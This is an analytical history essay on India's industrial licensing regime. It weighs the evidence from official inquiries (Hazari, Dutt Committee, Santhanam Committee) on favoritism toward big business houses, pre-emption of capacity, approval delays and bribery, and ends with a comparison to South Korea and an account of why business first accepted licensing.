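Industrial licenses had no market price for Krueger to use, but the government kept records of who applied for them and who got them. Three official inquiries in the 1960s examined the large business houses, and two of them, by Hazari and by the Dutt Committee, worked mainly from government papers. They investigated whether the houses got more than their share of licenses. They also covered pre-emption, which means obtaining licenses to keep rivals out, even if the holder never builds the capacity.

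### Hazari's sources

In July 1966 the Planning Commission asked Hazari to review industrial licensing and gave him its files on the Licensing Committee and the Capital Goods Committee. He took his figures from the committees' papers. As far as Hazari knew, nobody had ever added up the investment and imports that applicants proposed, and officials had not used these figures for planning.

His interim report covered 1959, 1960 and the period from January 1964 to June 1966, with a separate study of the Birla group that went back to 1957. The final report of September 1967 added 1961–63.

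Hazari warned that his figures were only rough indicators. He thought there were probably many licenses for products on the free list, but these are missing because the applications never went to the Licensing Committee. For products on the rejection list, the committee usually received only the applicant's name, the product and the state. Even the papers on merit-list cases often left out the planned investment. Senior officials settled some deferred cases "on file", and their decisions do not appear in the committee's papers. The papers also do not show whether successful applicants built anything.

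### Who applied and who won approval

The interim report compared "large and medium" groups, including foreign multinationals and Indian houses such as Tata and Birla, with the rest of the private sector.

| Large and medium groups' share of the private sector | 1959 | 1960 | 1964–June 1966 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 20% | 25% | 29% |
| Investment applied for | 38% | 43% | 47% |
| Approvals | 28% | 27% | 30% |
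| Investment approved | 47% | 49% | 50% |

The groups' share of applications seems to have risen a good deal, but their share of approvals hardly changed. Hazari pointed out that one innocent reason for the rise was that many small firms no longer had to apply after the exemption limit for new factories went up in 1960 and 1964. This would have had much less effect on the investment shares, since most of the investment was in a few big projects.

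The 20 percent figure for 1959 also looks wrong. Hazari's detailed table for that year lists 277 applications from these groups out of 1,074 with investment data, or 26 percent. The difference greatly affects how favored the groups appear. They won 191 approvals that year, and other private applicants won 491. If the groups had made only 20 percent of the applications, their success rate would have been 88 percent, against 57 percent for everyone else. On the detailed figures, the rates were 69 percent and 62 percent.

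The final report has better data for this comparison because Hazari removed the deferred applications that he had sometimes counted more than once. It singles out 28 Indian houses that had each applied to invest more than 100 million rupees.

| Applicant, 1959–June 1966 | Applications | Approvals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 9,386 | 5,795 | 62% |
| The 28 houses | 1,961 | 1,233 | 63% |
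| Birla | 683 | 364 | 53% |
| Tata | 112 | 94 | 84% |

The 28 business houses made 21 percent of the applications and won 21 percent of the approvals. Birla had a smaller share of its applications approved than average, but it won approval for roughly 70 percent of the investment it proposed, about the same as other applicants.

The big houses' share of approved investment was not clearly growing either. The 28 houses' share fell from 46 percent in 1959–60 to 39 percent in 1964–66, although the share of the four largest applicants among them rose from 22 to 26 percent. Birla's share fell from 18 to 13 percent. These trends depend heavily on the starting year. In the interim report, Birla's share of approved private investment jumped from 10.5 percent in 1959 to 24.7 percent in 1960, so any comparison that starts in 1960 will show a decline.

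### What success rates can prove about favoritism

The 28 big houses did not have a much higher success rate than other applicants. This is decent evidence against the crudest form of favoritism, in which officials simply approved the big houses' applications. It is much weaker evidence against subtler forms, because firms chose what to apply for.

A business house that officials favor can still have an ordinary success rate, because it may respond by applying for weaker projects. For example, a house might submit ten strong projects and have nine approved. If it learns that officials are well disposed toward it, it may also submit ten weak projects and get three approved that officials would have refused from a stranger. Its success rate would then fall from 90 to 60 percent. Birla's many applications and middling success rate could reflect this kind of favoritism, or the group may simply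 have asked for too much.

A high success rate is just as hard to interpret. Tata's 84 percent could mean that officials favored it, or that it applied only when it had a good case. Hazari's remark that Tata had hardly been active for a group of its size fits the second explanation.

A better test would compare similar proposals for the same product at about the same time, some from large houses and some from outsiders. The Licensing Committee's papers were poorly suited to this because so many omitted even the planned investment. The missing free-list cases matter little, since officials had almost no discretion over them. The missing decisions that senior officials made "on file" matter more, because a well-connected applicant would have had the most to gain from them.

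Success rates also leave out the firms that never applied. If small manufacturers didn't apply because they expected to be refused, licensing favored the large houses in a way that could not be seen in any count of applications.

### The Birla applications

Birla was India's second-largest business group in the late 1950s, with more than 300 companies. From 1957 to June 1966 it made 938 applications, including some that the committee considered more than once, and won 375 approvals. The applications covered almost every industrial product that India could make except basic steel and electric power. Birla often tried again when the committee deferred or rejected a proposal, and it submitted several at once when an opening appeared.

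Hazari then tried to find out what happened to the 375. Of these, 51 needed no imported equipment, and 29 were in cotton and coal, which had their own foreign exchange procedure. He matched another 80 to an approval from the Capital Goods Committee. A further 209 needed imported machinery but did not seem to have received the committee's clearance, and most of the remaining handful were still under consideration.

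Hazari wrote that someone "in a rash mood" might say Birla failed to follow up about half its licenses. He was right to be cautious, because the Licensing Committee's papers did not match well with the Capital Goods Committee's. The Capital Goods Committee had approved another 119 Birla proposals that he could not find in the Licensing Committee's papers. If each belonged to a different one of the 209 licenses with no apparent follow-up, only 90 such licenses would remain, or 24 percent of the approvals instead of 56.

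Another problem is that some of these projects may still have been waiting for foreign exchange. At least 87 of the 209 approvals dated from 1964 or later, and the Capital Goods Committee had a long backlog of cases awaiting foreign exchange. Birla's figure also needs to be compared with those of other firms, many of which left licenses unused. In January 1964, large and medium groups held only 47 of the 251 licenses that had gone more than a year without foreign exchange clearance.

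Hazari checked company accounts and found that several Birla companies that repeatedly applied for licenses had almost no assets. One of them, Manjushree Industries, held licenses or letters of intent for acrylic fiber, bamboo pulp, steel castings and cotton spinning. Its share capital in September 1964 was 5,000 rupees, about $1,000. Another, Bikaner Commercial, got a license to make industrial explosives, could not raise the money, and proposed to transfer the license to a tea company under the same management. These empty balance sheets suggest that officials issued licenses without checking whether applicants could use them. They do not prove that the group never meant to build, since a large group can reasonably use a new company for a new project.

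### How pre-emption would work

Officials counted licensed capacity against a plan target, so a firm could keep rivals out by obtaining a licence for a factory and then not building it, which would not work in an ordinary market.

Suppose the plan calls for 10,000 air compressors a year and officials license 12,000. They usually licensed 10 to 25 percent more than the target, mostly near the start of the plan period. One business house applies through four of its companies and wins two licenses for 3,000 compressors each, but builds nothing. Other firms get licenses for the remaining 6,000 and build their factories. A newcomer with money and a good design then applies. Officials refuse on the ground that the industry already has enough capacity, because their records show 12,000 compressors a year even though India makes only 6,000.

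An established manufacturer of a related product would also need a license to add compressors as a "new article" if it had fixed assets of more than 2.5 million rupees, and officials could reject its application for the same reason. Hazari thought this rule protected license holders from the existing firms best able to compete with them.

A business house lost very little by holding an unused license. Officials rarely checked on progress, and according to Hazari, even the authorities did not know how much total investment the outstanding licenses committed the country to. A house could still benefit from a failed application, because a deferred or rejected proposal stayed on the waiting list ahead of newer ones. If all of a house's applications succeeded, it could stagger construction to suit its finances.

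Incumbents have the strongest motive. A business house that already makes compressors gains from every rival it keeps out, since import controls have removed foreign competition too, while a house that makes none gains only the chance to enter later.

A house could hold several licenses without wanting to exclude anyone. A house that wanted one factory might apply twice to improve its odds. If each application had an even chance of success, it would get at least one license three times out of four and both one time out of four. The spare license would block a rival just as effectively as one obtained for that purpose.

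Hazari's conclusion shifted somewhat between the two reports. In the interim report, he said he could not tell from his data whether Birla's applications had shut out other firms, but he thought it "to some extent legitimate to infer" that Birla tended to pre-empt capacity in many industries.

The final report, in 1967, added a table of selected products for which houses had applied more than once. Hazari accepted that some repeat applications were unavoidable, and even welcome, over seven and a half years. But he thought the pattern justified a presumption that houses made multiple applications to foreclose capacity, and that this was "particularly true" of Birla. He still called it an open question whether the applications had blocked other firms.

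This seems slightly too confident about the motive, since applicants had good reason to apply twice. The effect may have been easier to establish. That would have required listing the refused applicants for each product and comparing them with the unused licenses that officials had counted when refusing them. Hazari did not take his comparison with the capital goods papers any further, and hoped that a better-equipped government committee would.

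### The Monopolies Inquiry Commission

The Monopolies Inquiry Commission, led by the Supreme Court judge K. C. Dasgupta, had already reported in 1965. It studied markets instead of license applications. For each product, it added up the market shares of the three largest producers and called concentration high if the total was at least 75 percent, medium if it was between 60 and 75 percent, and low if it was between 50 and 60 percent.

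The Monopolies Inquiry Commission found significant concentration in consumer industries, along with price fixing, exclusive contracts and discrimination against some buyers, according to The 1991 Project's online summary, *Report of the Monopolies Inquiry Commission (1965), chaired by K. C. Dasgupta*. The commission did not think concentration was bad in itself, since large producers could have lower costs. It recommended a permanent body to investigate restrictive practices and drafted the bill that inspired the 1969 monopolies law.

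The 1991 Project also describes two ways the controls helped big business. Large firms found it easier to raise capital because they seemed less risky, and foreign manufacturers that could not export to India needed Indian partners and tended to choose big ones. Large firms could have had both advantages even if every licensing official had been fair.

A three-firm share is a poor way to detect what Hazari later found in the Birla papers. A house can make a hundred products and control much of industry without being among the top three producers of any of them. The commission recognized this countrywide concentration as well as concentration in single products. One member, R. C. Dutt, dissented partly because he thought countrywide concentration deserved more attention than dominance in single products, which economic factors could explain. He also thought licensing, though inefficient, could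 help check the power of the big houses.

### The Dutt Committee

The government then appointed a committee to examine licensing over the previous decade. Its first chairman, M. S. Thacker, resigned, and Subimal Dutt took over. Dutt was the Central Vigilance Commissioner, the head of the government's anti-corruption body. The committee reported in 1969.

The Dutt Committee sorted large firms into 73 large business houses and 60 large independent companies. The 20 biggest houses each had assets above 350 million rupees. The committee compared the two groups' licenses, their machinery imports and how far they had built what they were licensed to build. It also studied 23 industries in detail.

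The 1991 Project's *Report of the Industrial Licensing Policy Enquiry Committee (1969)* describes the committee as unsparing toward the big business houses. The committee found that officials had given the same house several licenses in the same industry, often for excessive capacity, and had let private firms into fields meant for the public sector. Some firms with permission to import machinery had used it to build more capacity than their licenses allowed, and later asked the government to legalize the excess.

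Pre-emption, in which a firm holds a license but does not build, can benefit firms that install unauthorized capacity. If officials refuse new licenses because unused ones fill the target, an incumbent can quietly install extra machines to serve the unmet demand. An outsider cannot easily do the same because it has no existing license under which to conceal its production. The committee found that building above the licensed level was more common than pre-emption.

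The Dutt Committee's conclusions on the large houses were milder than this list suggests. Forum of Free Enterprise's *An Analysis of Dutt Committee Report on Industrial Licensing* (1969), a hostile pamphlet from a pro-business group, quotes the committee as finding that large firms as a whole "did not obtain a disproportionate share" of licenses in any significant sense, and that only a few houses did. The committee also wrote that failure to use a license was "not by itself proof of pre-emption". To identify pre-emption, it looked for products with few licenses, where officials had refused other applicants and the license holders had then built little. This test is much better than counting applications, and only a few cases met it.

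The committee made less progress on the specific allegations against Birla that the government had referred to it. It reported that it could not fully investigate many of them, according to a government statement of August 1969 in Parliament of India's *Industrial Licensing Policy* (1969).

### The reply from business

The pamphlet argued that the committee's own figures cleared most large firms.

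| | Share of all licenses | Share of private companies' licenses | Licenses implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73 large houses | 24% | 32% | 69% |
| 60 large independent companies | 4% | 6% | 87% |
| Other companies | 44% | 59% | 65% |

On these figures, the large houses implemented their licenses about as well as smaller companies did. This seriously weakens the claim that they routinely collected licenses to keep others out, although averages can hide a few bad cases. The committee said the large houses' record would have been much better without three of them.

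The Forum of Free Enterprise's reply is weaker on the share of licenses. It complained that counting licenses was misleading, because one license might cover more capacity than several small ones, but then relied on such a count to argue that 24 percent was modest. In Hazari's figures, the large and medium groups won 30 percent of private approvals in 1964–66 but half of the approved investment. The committee's data on machinery also suggest that a count understates the large houses' share. Their proposed imports of capital goods came to 79 percent of their paid-up capital, against 42 percent for other companies. The pamphlet reasonably objected that the capital figures dated from 1958–59, which would exaggerate the ratio for any firm that had grown since.

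The pamphlet also cited the committee's table of rejections to argue that large firms prepared better applications. The table's figures for incomplete applications were 39 percent for other companies and 17 percent for large firms. These appear to be shares of all incomplete applications, not the rate within each group. Other companies held nearly twice as many licenses as the large houses and probably applied far more often, so they would likely have more rejections of every kind even if their applications were just as good.

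Some of its other criticisms were stronger. The committee relied on the papers and called no witnesses about its findings, so it could not ask a minister or an official why a particular house had received a license. It also treated licenses above the plan target as suspicious when the target itself might have been too low, as seems to have happened with baby food. An *Economic & Political Weekly* editorial, which the Forum of Free Enterprise reprinted, complained that the committee had paid no worthwhile attention to technology or organization. Both affect how large an efficient firm needs to be, and so how many licenses it might reasonably hold.

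F. A. Mehta, an economic adviser to the Tata group, argued in *Industrial Licensing and Economic Growth in India* (1969) that licensing, by restricting entry, had helped produce the concentration it was supposed to prevent. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but his argument does not depend on anyone having favored Tata or Birla. If early licenses keep later applicants out, firms with the staff and money to apply first will do well even when officials are honest.

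### Why licensing survived the inquiries

Hazari recommended much less licensing. He wanted to raise the exemption limit for new factories from 2.5 million to 10 million rupees and ease the rules for expansions similarly. Officials would then have handled less than a quarter of the applications but still covered about three-quarters of the investment. He also proposed that licenses lapse if the holder had not made real progress within two years. Under his proposals, a business house would normally get only one license for any major product, and the largest houses could not expand in certain traditional industries.

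The Dutt Committee also wanted to keep licensing with changes, but it leaned toward stricter control. According to the Forum of Free Enterprise, it called for more "rigour of licensing" even in industries the government had recently freed. The government then restricted the largest business houses to core industries in 1970, and officials had to decide which house an applicant belonged to as well as whether the country needed its factory.

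## Evidence on delay and bribery

Counts of approvals don't show how long applicants waited or what they paid. According to The 1991 Project's *Final Report of the Industries Development Procedures Committee*, a new factory needed six permissions in the early 1960s. In 1964 the government asked a committee under the civil servant T. Swaminathan to simplify the procedures. The committee proposed that officials give some projects outside the key industries their clearances within three months if foreign exchange was not an obstacle, and the government agreed in principle.

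### How long approval took

The 1952 rules gave the ministry three months to decide on an industrial license. On 24 March 1969, F. A. Ahmed, the minister for industrial development, told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, that the intention was to decide within three months. He also gave average times, which appear in the Lok Sabha's *Grant of Registration Certificates and Industrial Licences to Firms* (1969). For imports, the economist Arvind Panagariya gave rough times, without naming a source, in *India's Trade Policy (1940-1965)*, a recorded conversation with Rajagopalan.

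| Stage | Period | Time taken | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial license, average | Some time before 1969 | About 165 days | Lok Sabha |
| Industrial license, ministry's part, average | Early 1969 | 90 to 95 days | Lok Sabha |
| Imports in general | Up to about 1965 | 5 to 7 months | Panagariya and Rajagopalan |
| Imports of capital goods | Up to about 1965 | About 18 months | Panagariya and Rajagopalan |

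The digitized debate gives the older average as 65 days. This must be a scanning error, because another member understood the average to have fallen to 90 or 95 days, and the first digit of many other numbers is missing from the scan. Ahmed gave a separate figure for the Licensing Committee, which could be 40 or 140 days because the scan may have lost a digit there too. The whole process therefore probably took longer than the ministry's average.

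The backlog also suggests longer waits. Of the 905 applications that arrived in 1968, officials had disposed of 369, the committee was considering 155, and about 381 were pending. If applications had arrived evenly through the year and officials had taken them in order, the oldest of the 536 undecided ones would have been about seven months old at the end of the year. Ahmed replied that most of the pending ones had come in toward the end of 1968, which would make the true wait shorter.

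The average time for completed cases can be short even when many applicants are still waiting. If ten firms apply in January, and officials approve six within two months but the other four are still waiting in December, the average for completed cases is two months at most. S. K. Tapuriah, an opposition member, made the related complaint in the debate that Ahmed's averages came from a sample of selected cases.

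The queue for machinery imports was much worse. On 1 January 1964, according to Hazari, 251 projects with industrial licenses had been waiting more than a year for foreign exchange. They needed imports worth 2,310 million rupees.

| Year of industrial license | Projects still waiting in January 1964 | Imports needed (Rs million) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1959 | 17 | 90 |
| 1959 | 4 | Negligible |
| 1960 | 72 | 570 |
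| 1961 | 89 | 1,070 |
| 1962 | 69 | 580 |
| **Total** | **251** | **2,310** |

At least 93 of these projects had been waiting for three years or more. At the Third Plan's rate of capital goods licensing, the backlog equaled almost three years of imports. Some license holders, especially those from before 1959, had probably given up or had never meant to build. The count of unfinished cases also leaves out projects that got their foreign exchange quickly, so it is good evidence that very long waits were common enough to matter, but it does not show how long the typical project waited.

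Better procedures could not have cleared most of this backlog. The Capital Goods Committee had almost no free foreign exchange to give out, so even if its staff had worked twice as fast, applicants would still have had to find a foreign lender or wait. Granting an industrial license, by contrast, took only officials' time, so delay at that stage was closer to pure waste, except where officials held back a license because they knew there was no foreign exchange.

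### What waiting cost firms

Suppose the compressor company in Madras has spent 2 million rupees on land and a building when it applies to import its machines. At 10 percent annual interest, an 18-month wait costs it 300,000 rupees, or 5 percent of the 6 million it plans to spend on equipment. It could avoid this by delaying construction until the machines were certain to arrive, but then it would start production even later.

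Once a factory was running, an unpredictable wait for imports could cost it more than a long one. If imported bearings always took six months, the company could apply six months ahead and receive each batch just as the last one ran out. If they took anywhere from five to seven months, it had to plan for seven, and whenever they came in five it had to store an extra two months' supply. The company could not buy more bearings than its license listed, so it had a reason to exaggerate its needs.

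The lack of a cheap part could also leave an expensive machine idle. Panagariya gives the example of firms that could import photographic equipment but could not use it once the bulbs burned out, because they had no license for new ones. In an ordinary market, a firm would pay a high price for a bulb and find a seller, but under Indian rules the bulb had to pass the same two tests as any other import.

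Long waits also meant that firms built for a market that had changed. The clearest examples are from the public sector. Ahmed told the Lok Sabha that many plants were idle because planners had set their targets without foreseeing what would slow demand, and because the state investment they had expected five or six years earlier had not come. The government's heavy electrical plants could make equipment for about 4.5 million kilowatts of power stations a year, but would stay idle unless the government found the money to order that much. This problem came from the shortage of government money rather than the licensing queue. But a private company that planned a factory during the boom of the early 1960s and received its machines 18 months late could easily open in the recession that followed.

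Slow approvals gave firms reasons to build plants of the wrong size. A company that expects to sell 1,000 compressors a year now and 1,500 in five years would normally build for 1,000 and expand later. If expanding means another year or two of applications, it has reason to ask for 1,500 at the start and leave a third of the plant idle. Other firms had a reason to stay below the exemption limit of 2.5 million rupees. S. Kundu, another member in the 1969 debate, alleged that the five biggest business houses were putting up numerous factories below the limit. Ahmed said his ministry was examining the matter. If Kundu was right, the houses were accepting higher unit costs to avoid either the wait for approval or scrutiny of their size.

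S. R. Damani, who had opened the debate, blamed avoidable delays for part of India's import bill. He said that the Fourth Plan called for 3.7 million tonnes of fertilizer production, but the government had issued licenses for only 2.3 million. Meanwhile, India was importing fertilizer with the scarce foreign exchange that licensing was meant to save. His point is fair for the 1.4 million tonnes without licenses, but a license did not guarantee that a factory would be built. By Damani's own account, the Third Plan had aimed for 800,000 tonnes and achieved 500,000.

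Established firms could gain from delay. If a new compressor maker had to wait 18 months for machines, the existing makers had another 18 months without its competition. They had little reason to campaign for faster decisions on other firms' applications.

### What the Santhanam Committee heard

Applicants who could not wait paid people to follow up their files. The Monopolies Inquiry Commission, which Damani quoted in the 1969 debate, found that businessmen had to spend large sums on Delhi offices, lavish parties, repeated flights and highly paid "contact-men". Most of this spending was legal. The best-known evidence of illegal spending comes from the Santhanam Committee, which the government appointed in 1962 under K. Santhanam, a member of Parliament.

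The Santhanam Committee consisted of Santhanam, four other members of Parliament and two senior officers, according to the Central Bureau of Communication's *Santhanam Committee*. It examined corruption in government departments, but corruption among ministers was outside its terms of reference. The Estimates Committee (1968) recorded that the government set up the Central Vigilance Commission on the basis of the Santhanam Committee's interim report of February 1963. The government accepted 106 of the Santhanam Committee's 137 recommendations.

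The committee relied on witnesses, including heads of departments and trade associations. The Federation of Indian Chambers of Commerce refused to meet it. The committee's account of the causes of corruption, reproduced in IAS Exam Portal's *Gist of Important National Administrative Committees Report*, describes "speed money" as fairly common, particularly for licenses and permits. People who paid it generally wanted only to get their files moving, not to obtain anything unlawful. Some staff reportedly made a habit of doing nothing until someone paid them.

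One senior official told the committee that after superiors had approved an application, a subordinate would tell the applicant that the order existed but withhold it until the applicant paid. Such a bribe did not change the decision, and the subordinate could demand it only because he controlled the order.

The committee doubted that businessmen would spend so much "only for the purpose of getting things done quickly". It thought a large majority of high officials were incorruptible and would react strongly to a direct offer, so contact men studied each official's tastes and weaknesses and worked on those. The committee's suspicion is reasonable, but the amounts do not prove it. A firm that valued a license at 100,000 rupees a year could sensibly spend 40,000 to get it five months earlier.

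Some applicants had a stronger motive because they could resell their licenses. By the committee's lowest estimate, an import license for goods worth 100,000 rupees would itself sell for 100,000, so a trader without a factory had good reason to pretend to have one. The committee described businessmen who trafficked in licenses and obtained them in the names of bogus firms.

A court record on Indian Kanoon, a legal database, describes a fraudulent application for a firm called Taj Industries. Investigators found that the firm, its proprietor and the accountants who had certified how much material it used did not exist. The applicant had also submitted false declarations. Fraud like this did not necessarily require a corrupt official. The Public Accounts Committee blamed procedural loopholes for the frauds under the export promotion scheme that cost India 15 million rupees in foreign exchange.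 Import licenses had a space for the quantity of goods, but officials left it blank for everything except machinery.

### What a bribe bought

A firm might pay for speed, for a permission it was entitled to, or for one it should not have had. These payments do different kinds of damage, although witnesses often called them all "corruption" or "speed money".

A payment for speed may only change the order of the queue. Suppose a clerk handles 10 files a day and 100 are waiting. The firm at the back pays 50 rupees to go to the front and saves about nine days, while everyone else waits slightly longer. If all 100 firms pay, the order is the same as before and together they have spent 5,000 rupees. The payments could shorten the queue if they led the clerk to work harder. But they also give the clerk a reason to work slowly on the files of firms that have not paid, and the Santhanam Committee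 concluded that speed money had become one of the most serious causes of delay.

A bribe for a permission that a firm is already entitled to is more like a tax. The subordinate who held back a signed order made applying more expensive, though he did not send the license to the wrong firm. Some firms would decide that a small project was no longer worth the expense. A firm that refused to pay could lose a license that officials had already granted.

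When a firm pays for a permission it should not have, somebody else may go without. A bogus factory that gets a copper license leaves less copper for real ones. But breaking a bad rule can also do some good. If two compressor makers illegally swap copper for bearings, a bribe that persuades an inspector to ignore the swap lets both produce more.

Economists have disagreed about bribery partly because they compare it with different things. Nathaniel Leff argued in 1964 that corruption could help entrepreneurs get around restrictive monopolies, as Mushtaq Khan explains in *The Efficiency Implications of Corruption* (1996). Gunnar Myrdal argued in 1968 that the chance of bribes encouraged officials to create restrictions. Leff was comparing a country that had restrictions and bribes with one that had only the restrictions, while Myrdal was comparing it with one that had neither. Swapping copper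 for bearings is better than obeying the ban, but the firms would be better off still with no ban and no inspector to pay.

It is often impossible to tell whether a license applicant paid to speed up a decision or to influence it. For a product on the merit list, the Licensing Committee could reasonably approve or refuse an application. A firm that paid and was approved could therefore honestly believe it had only sped up the decision, while an unsuccessful rival could just as honestly believe the firm had bought the license.

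### The Pondicherry licenses

The import license case that caused the most trouble in Parliament concerned seven firms in Pondicherry, a small territory on the southeast coast. On 27 August 1974 the commerce minister gave the Rajya Sabha, the upper house, the names of 21 members of the Lok Sabha, the lower house, who had apparently recommended the firms for licenses. According to the Rajya Sabha's *Motion re. constitution of a Joint Committee* (1974), its members immediately wanted a parliamentary inquiry. Some on the government side thought that leaving it to the Central Bureau of Investigation, the national police agency, would weaken Parliament's powers.

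Lok Sabha's *Motion re* (1974) records that on 9 September the lower house took up a motion for a committee to examine the 21 "alleged signatures" on the recommendation. By 20 November the bureau had reported and the case had gone to court. In Lok Sabha's *Import Licence case* (1974), the Speaker recalled that many members resented the forging of their signatures. He thought the House had a direct interest because its members' honor was at stake.

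Opposition members kept pressing for a debate. In Lok Sabha's *Import Licence Case* (1974), the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, complained on 9 December that some of them were obstructing the work of the House. Lok Sabha's *Question of Privilege* (1974) records that the House was still dealing with a complaint of breach of privilege against the minister L. N. Mishra over the licenses two days later.

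Whoever forged the signatures must have thought that support from members of Parliament would help the firms. Nobody would bother if officials always allotted licenses by a fixed formula. But the forger may have been wrong, and the forgery does not establish that any official took money or that the signatures affected a decision. The case is better evidence of how applicants thought the system worked than of how officials decided.

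### The 1985 study of the black economy

Twenty years after the Santhanam Committee, India's tax authorities paid for a study of income that people hid from them. *Aspects of the Black Economy in India*, by Acharya, Chelliah and colleagues (1985) at the National Institute of Public Finance and Policy in Delhi, drew on official reports, economic data and many interviews, mostly with people who insisted on anonymity.

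They argued that a firm could face a demand for money at each approval, and at several levels of the same office. After it opened, it still had to deal with officials over import licenses, credit, power and transport. They quoted Vasant Sathe, a serving cabinet minister, who wrote in 1984 that a project's file passed from the lowest section officer to the highest minister, and that only unaccounted money would speed it up. The admission is significant because Sathe was describing his own government, though he was giving a general opinion and not reporting particular bribes.

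Acharya and colleagues also explained how bribery could lead to tax evasion. A company cannot enter a bribe in its accounts, so it needs unrecorded cash to pay it. If the company hides sales worth 50,000 rupees to get that cash, it also evades excise duty and income tax on those sales. Regular demands for bribes therefore gave even a fairly honest company a reason to keep some of its business off the books.

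Their informants thought that political parties had once raised much of their money from businessmen who wanted licenses, but that by the 1980s more of it came from government purchases and contracts. Some bribes changed the rules themselves, not just the handling of one application. Acharya and colleagues mentioned cases in which developers had paid to have city land rezoned, and thought that economic controls in general invited this. Such a payment would not show up in individual license files, because the firm would qualify under the new rule.

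### Why nobody knows how common bribery was

None of these sources can establish what share of license applicants paid bribes, how much they usually paid, or how often a bribe changed the outcome. A committee could hear the same stories whether clerks demanded money on 5 percent of files or 50 percent. Telling the difference would have required surveying a representative sample of applicants, including those with no complaint, and neither the Santhanam Committee nor Acharya and colleagues did this for licenses.

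Witnesses also had reasons to mislead. A firm that failed to get a license might blame bribery rather than its own weak proposal, and one that had paid a bribe to get a license would usually keep quiet. In the 1969 debate, Tapuriah accused the ruling party of using licenses to keep industrialists in line, and Ahmed flatly denied that political work counted, but both had obvious motives for their claims. The Santhanam Committee itself thought public impressions of corruption among politicians were "unfair and exaggerated".

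Many of the sources repeat each other, so there is less independent evidence than there appears to be. Acharya and colleagues cited the Santhanam Committee and a 1971 tax inquiry, and Krueger had also relied on the Santhanam Committee. Acharya and colleagues noted that virtually all knowledgeable observers blamed controls for much of the hidden income. That agreement is some evidence that controls were to blame, but some of these observers had probably read the same few reports.

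Criminal cases are no better as a measure of bribery. Heads of departments told the Santhanam Committee that they were sometimes morally certain an official was corrupt but could not get the formal proof they needed to act. A small number of convictions could therefore mean either little bribery or poor enforcement.

Researchers could get better evidence, as Robert Wade did in his study of canal irrigation in south India. Acharya and colleagues report that he visited one small area six times between 1976 and 1981 and talked repeatedly to dozens of engineers and officials as well as farmers, so he could compare what each side told him. He found that contractors paid officials a customary 8.5 percent of each maintenance contract, and that an executive engineer made at least 260,000 rupees a year illegally, about nine times the official salary.

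Wade's work also supports one part of Krueger's argument, that people compete for jobs that bring in bribes. Engineers paid between 50,000 and 400,000 rupees for a transfer to one of these posts. But the money went to the minister who controlled transfers, so it changed hands without using up resources. The competition would cause the waste in Krueger's model only if people also used up resources competing for the minister's post. Wade's evidence also comes from canal maintenance, not licensing. Nobody seems to have done similar work inside the Delhi offices that handled licenses, where a researcher would have had more trouble finding people willing to talk.

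It seems safe to conclude that license applicants often faced demands for speed money, since officials and businessmen described the practice over many years, though their accounts don't establish what percentage of applicants faced them. There is weaker evidence that bribes commonly decided who received industrial licenses.

### Why South Korea grew in spite of corruption

The amount of bribery may be a poor guide to the harm it does. In 1995 Roh Tae-woo, a former president of South Korea, admitted to accumulating about $650 million during five years in office. An Indian scandal of the same period involved only about $20 million, paid to about 30 politicians over two years. Yet South Korea had become rich much faster than India. Khan used this contrast to argue that the damage depends on how power is distributed between officials and the people they deal with.

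One alternative explanation is that India had too many offices that could each demand a bribe. Khan discusses a model of this by the economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny. Suppose 100 firms would build factories if bribes were zero, and each extra 1,000 rupees that a firm must pay in total bribes stops one of them. A single office that sells all the permissions makes the most money by charging each firm 50,000 rupees. Fifty firms then build, and the office collects 2.5 million rupees.

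Now suppose three offices each control one permission and set their bribes separately. Each would charge 25,000 rupees, because it ignores the bribes the other two lose when its own demand deters a firm. A firm must then pay 75,000 rupees in total, so only 25 firms build, and the offices together collect 1.875 million rupees. Fewer factories open even though officials take less money.

The Indian procedure resembles this case of many sellers, and Shleifer and Vishny also thought India was close to it. But Khan points out that the Philippines under Ferdinand Marcos, its dictator until 1986, was closer to having a single seller and still did badly. India had many sellers and did moderately well. The number of offices therefore explains at most some of the difference between countries.

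Khan looked instead at networks of patrons and clients, in which officials and politicians give out permissions and other favors in return for money or support. He argued that patrons in South Korea were strong enough to give a business a valuable right, protect that right, and take it away with little political difficulty. They expected to share in future profits, so they wanted productive firms to have the rights. A firm that could make more from a permission could also pay more for it.

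In his account, patrons in India were weaker and needed organized supporters to stay in power. They gave permissions to groups that could help them politically, even when other firms would have made better use of those permissions. It was hard to take a right away from a powerful group, so politicians tended to create new rights for other groups. Businessmen's bribes helped patrons build political factions, and what a businessman got in return depended more on how strong his faction was than on how good his factory was.

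Some of the evidence from licensing fits this account. Officials rarely checked on unused licenses, and firms asked the government to legalize unauthorized capacity. In South Korea in the 1980s, by contrast, President Chun Doo-hwan had the Kukje business group broken up after its chairman refused to make large payments to funds Chun had chosen. It is hard to imagine an Indian prime minister doing this to Tata or Birla.

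But the Kukje case doesn't fit the other half of Khan's argument well. Chun punished a business group for not paying him rather than for being unproductive, and a South Korean court ruled the breakup illegal in 1993. The case is good evidence that the president was powerful, but it does not show that he used his power to help efficient firms. Khan also does not measure officials' power separately from economic performance, which makes it tempting to conclude that patrons were strong wherever growth was fast.

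South Korea and India differed in too many other ways for this comparison to be conclusive. Panagariya notes that South Korea devalued its currency heavily in the early 1960s, had no licensing like India's, and quickly began to export light manufactured goods. Those policies could explain much of its growth even if its officials were no better than India's at choosing firms. The Indian scandal that Khan used also became public more than four years after the government had abolished most industrial licensing, so it is better evidence about Indian politics than about the license raj.

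## Who defended licensing, and why it ended in 1991

Firms spent heavily to get licenses, but for most of the period they did not campaign against licensing itself. Many industrialists had supported it at the start, and established firms later built their businesses around it. Politicians and officials had their own reasons to keep it.

### Why business accepted licensing at first

Venkatesan argues in The India Forum that industrial licensing was above all a political project. At independence, India contained more than 500 princely states, and some regions wanted to become separate countries. Under the British, the provinces had largely overseen industry. A law that let the central government decide who could build a cement works helped establish that India had one national economy and that the new government was in charge of it.

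Licensing was also cheaper than nationalization. The constitution required the government to compensate the owners of any business it took over, and the government had neither the money nor the administrators to do this on a large scale. Mahtab, the commerce minister, presented licensing as the best alternative to both nationalization and a free economy. Ministers could therefore reassure both sides. They told industrialists they would use their powers only against erring firms, and told members of Parliament who wanted nationalization that the law did not rule it out.

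Capital was so scarce that industrialists needed the state's help, which came with regulation. By taking part, they could influence the rules and have some protection in case socialists or communists gained more power.

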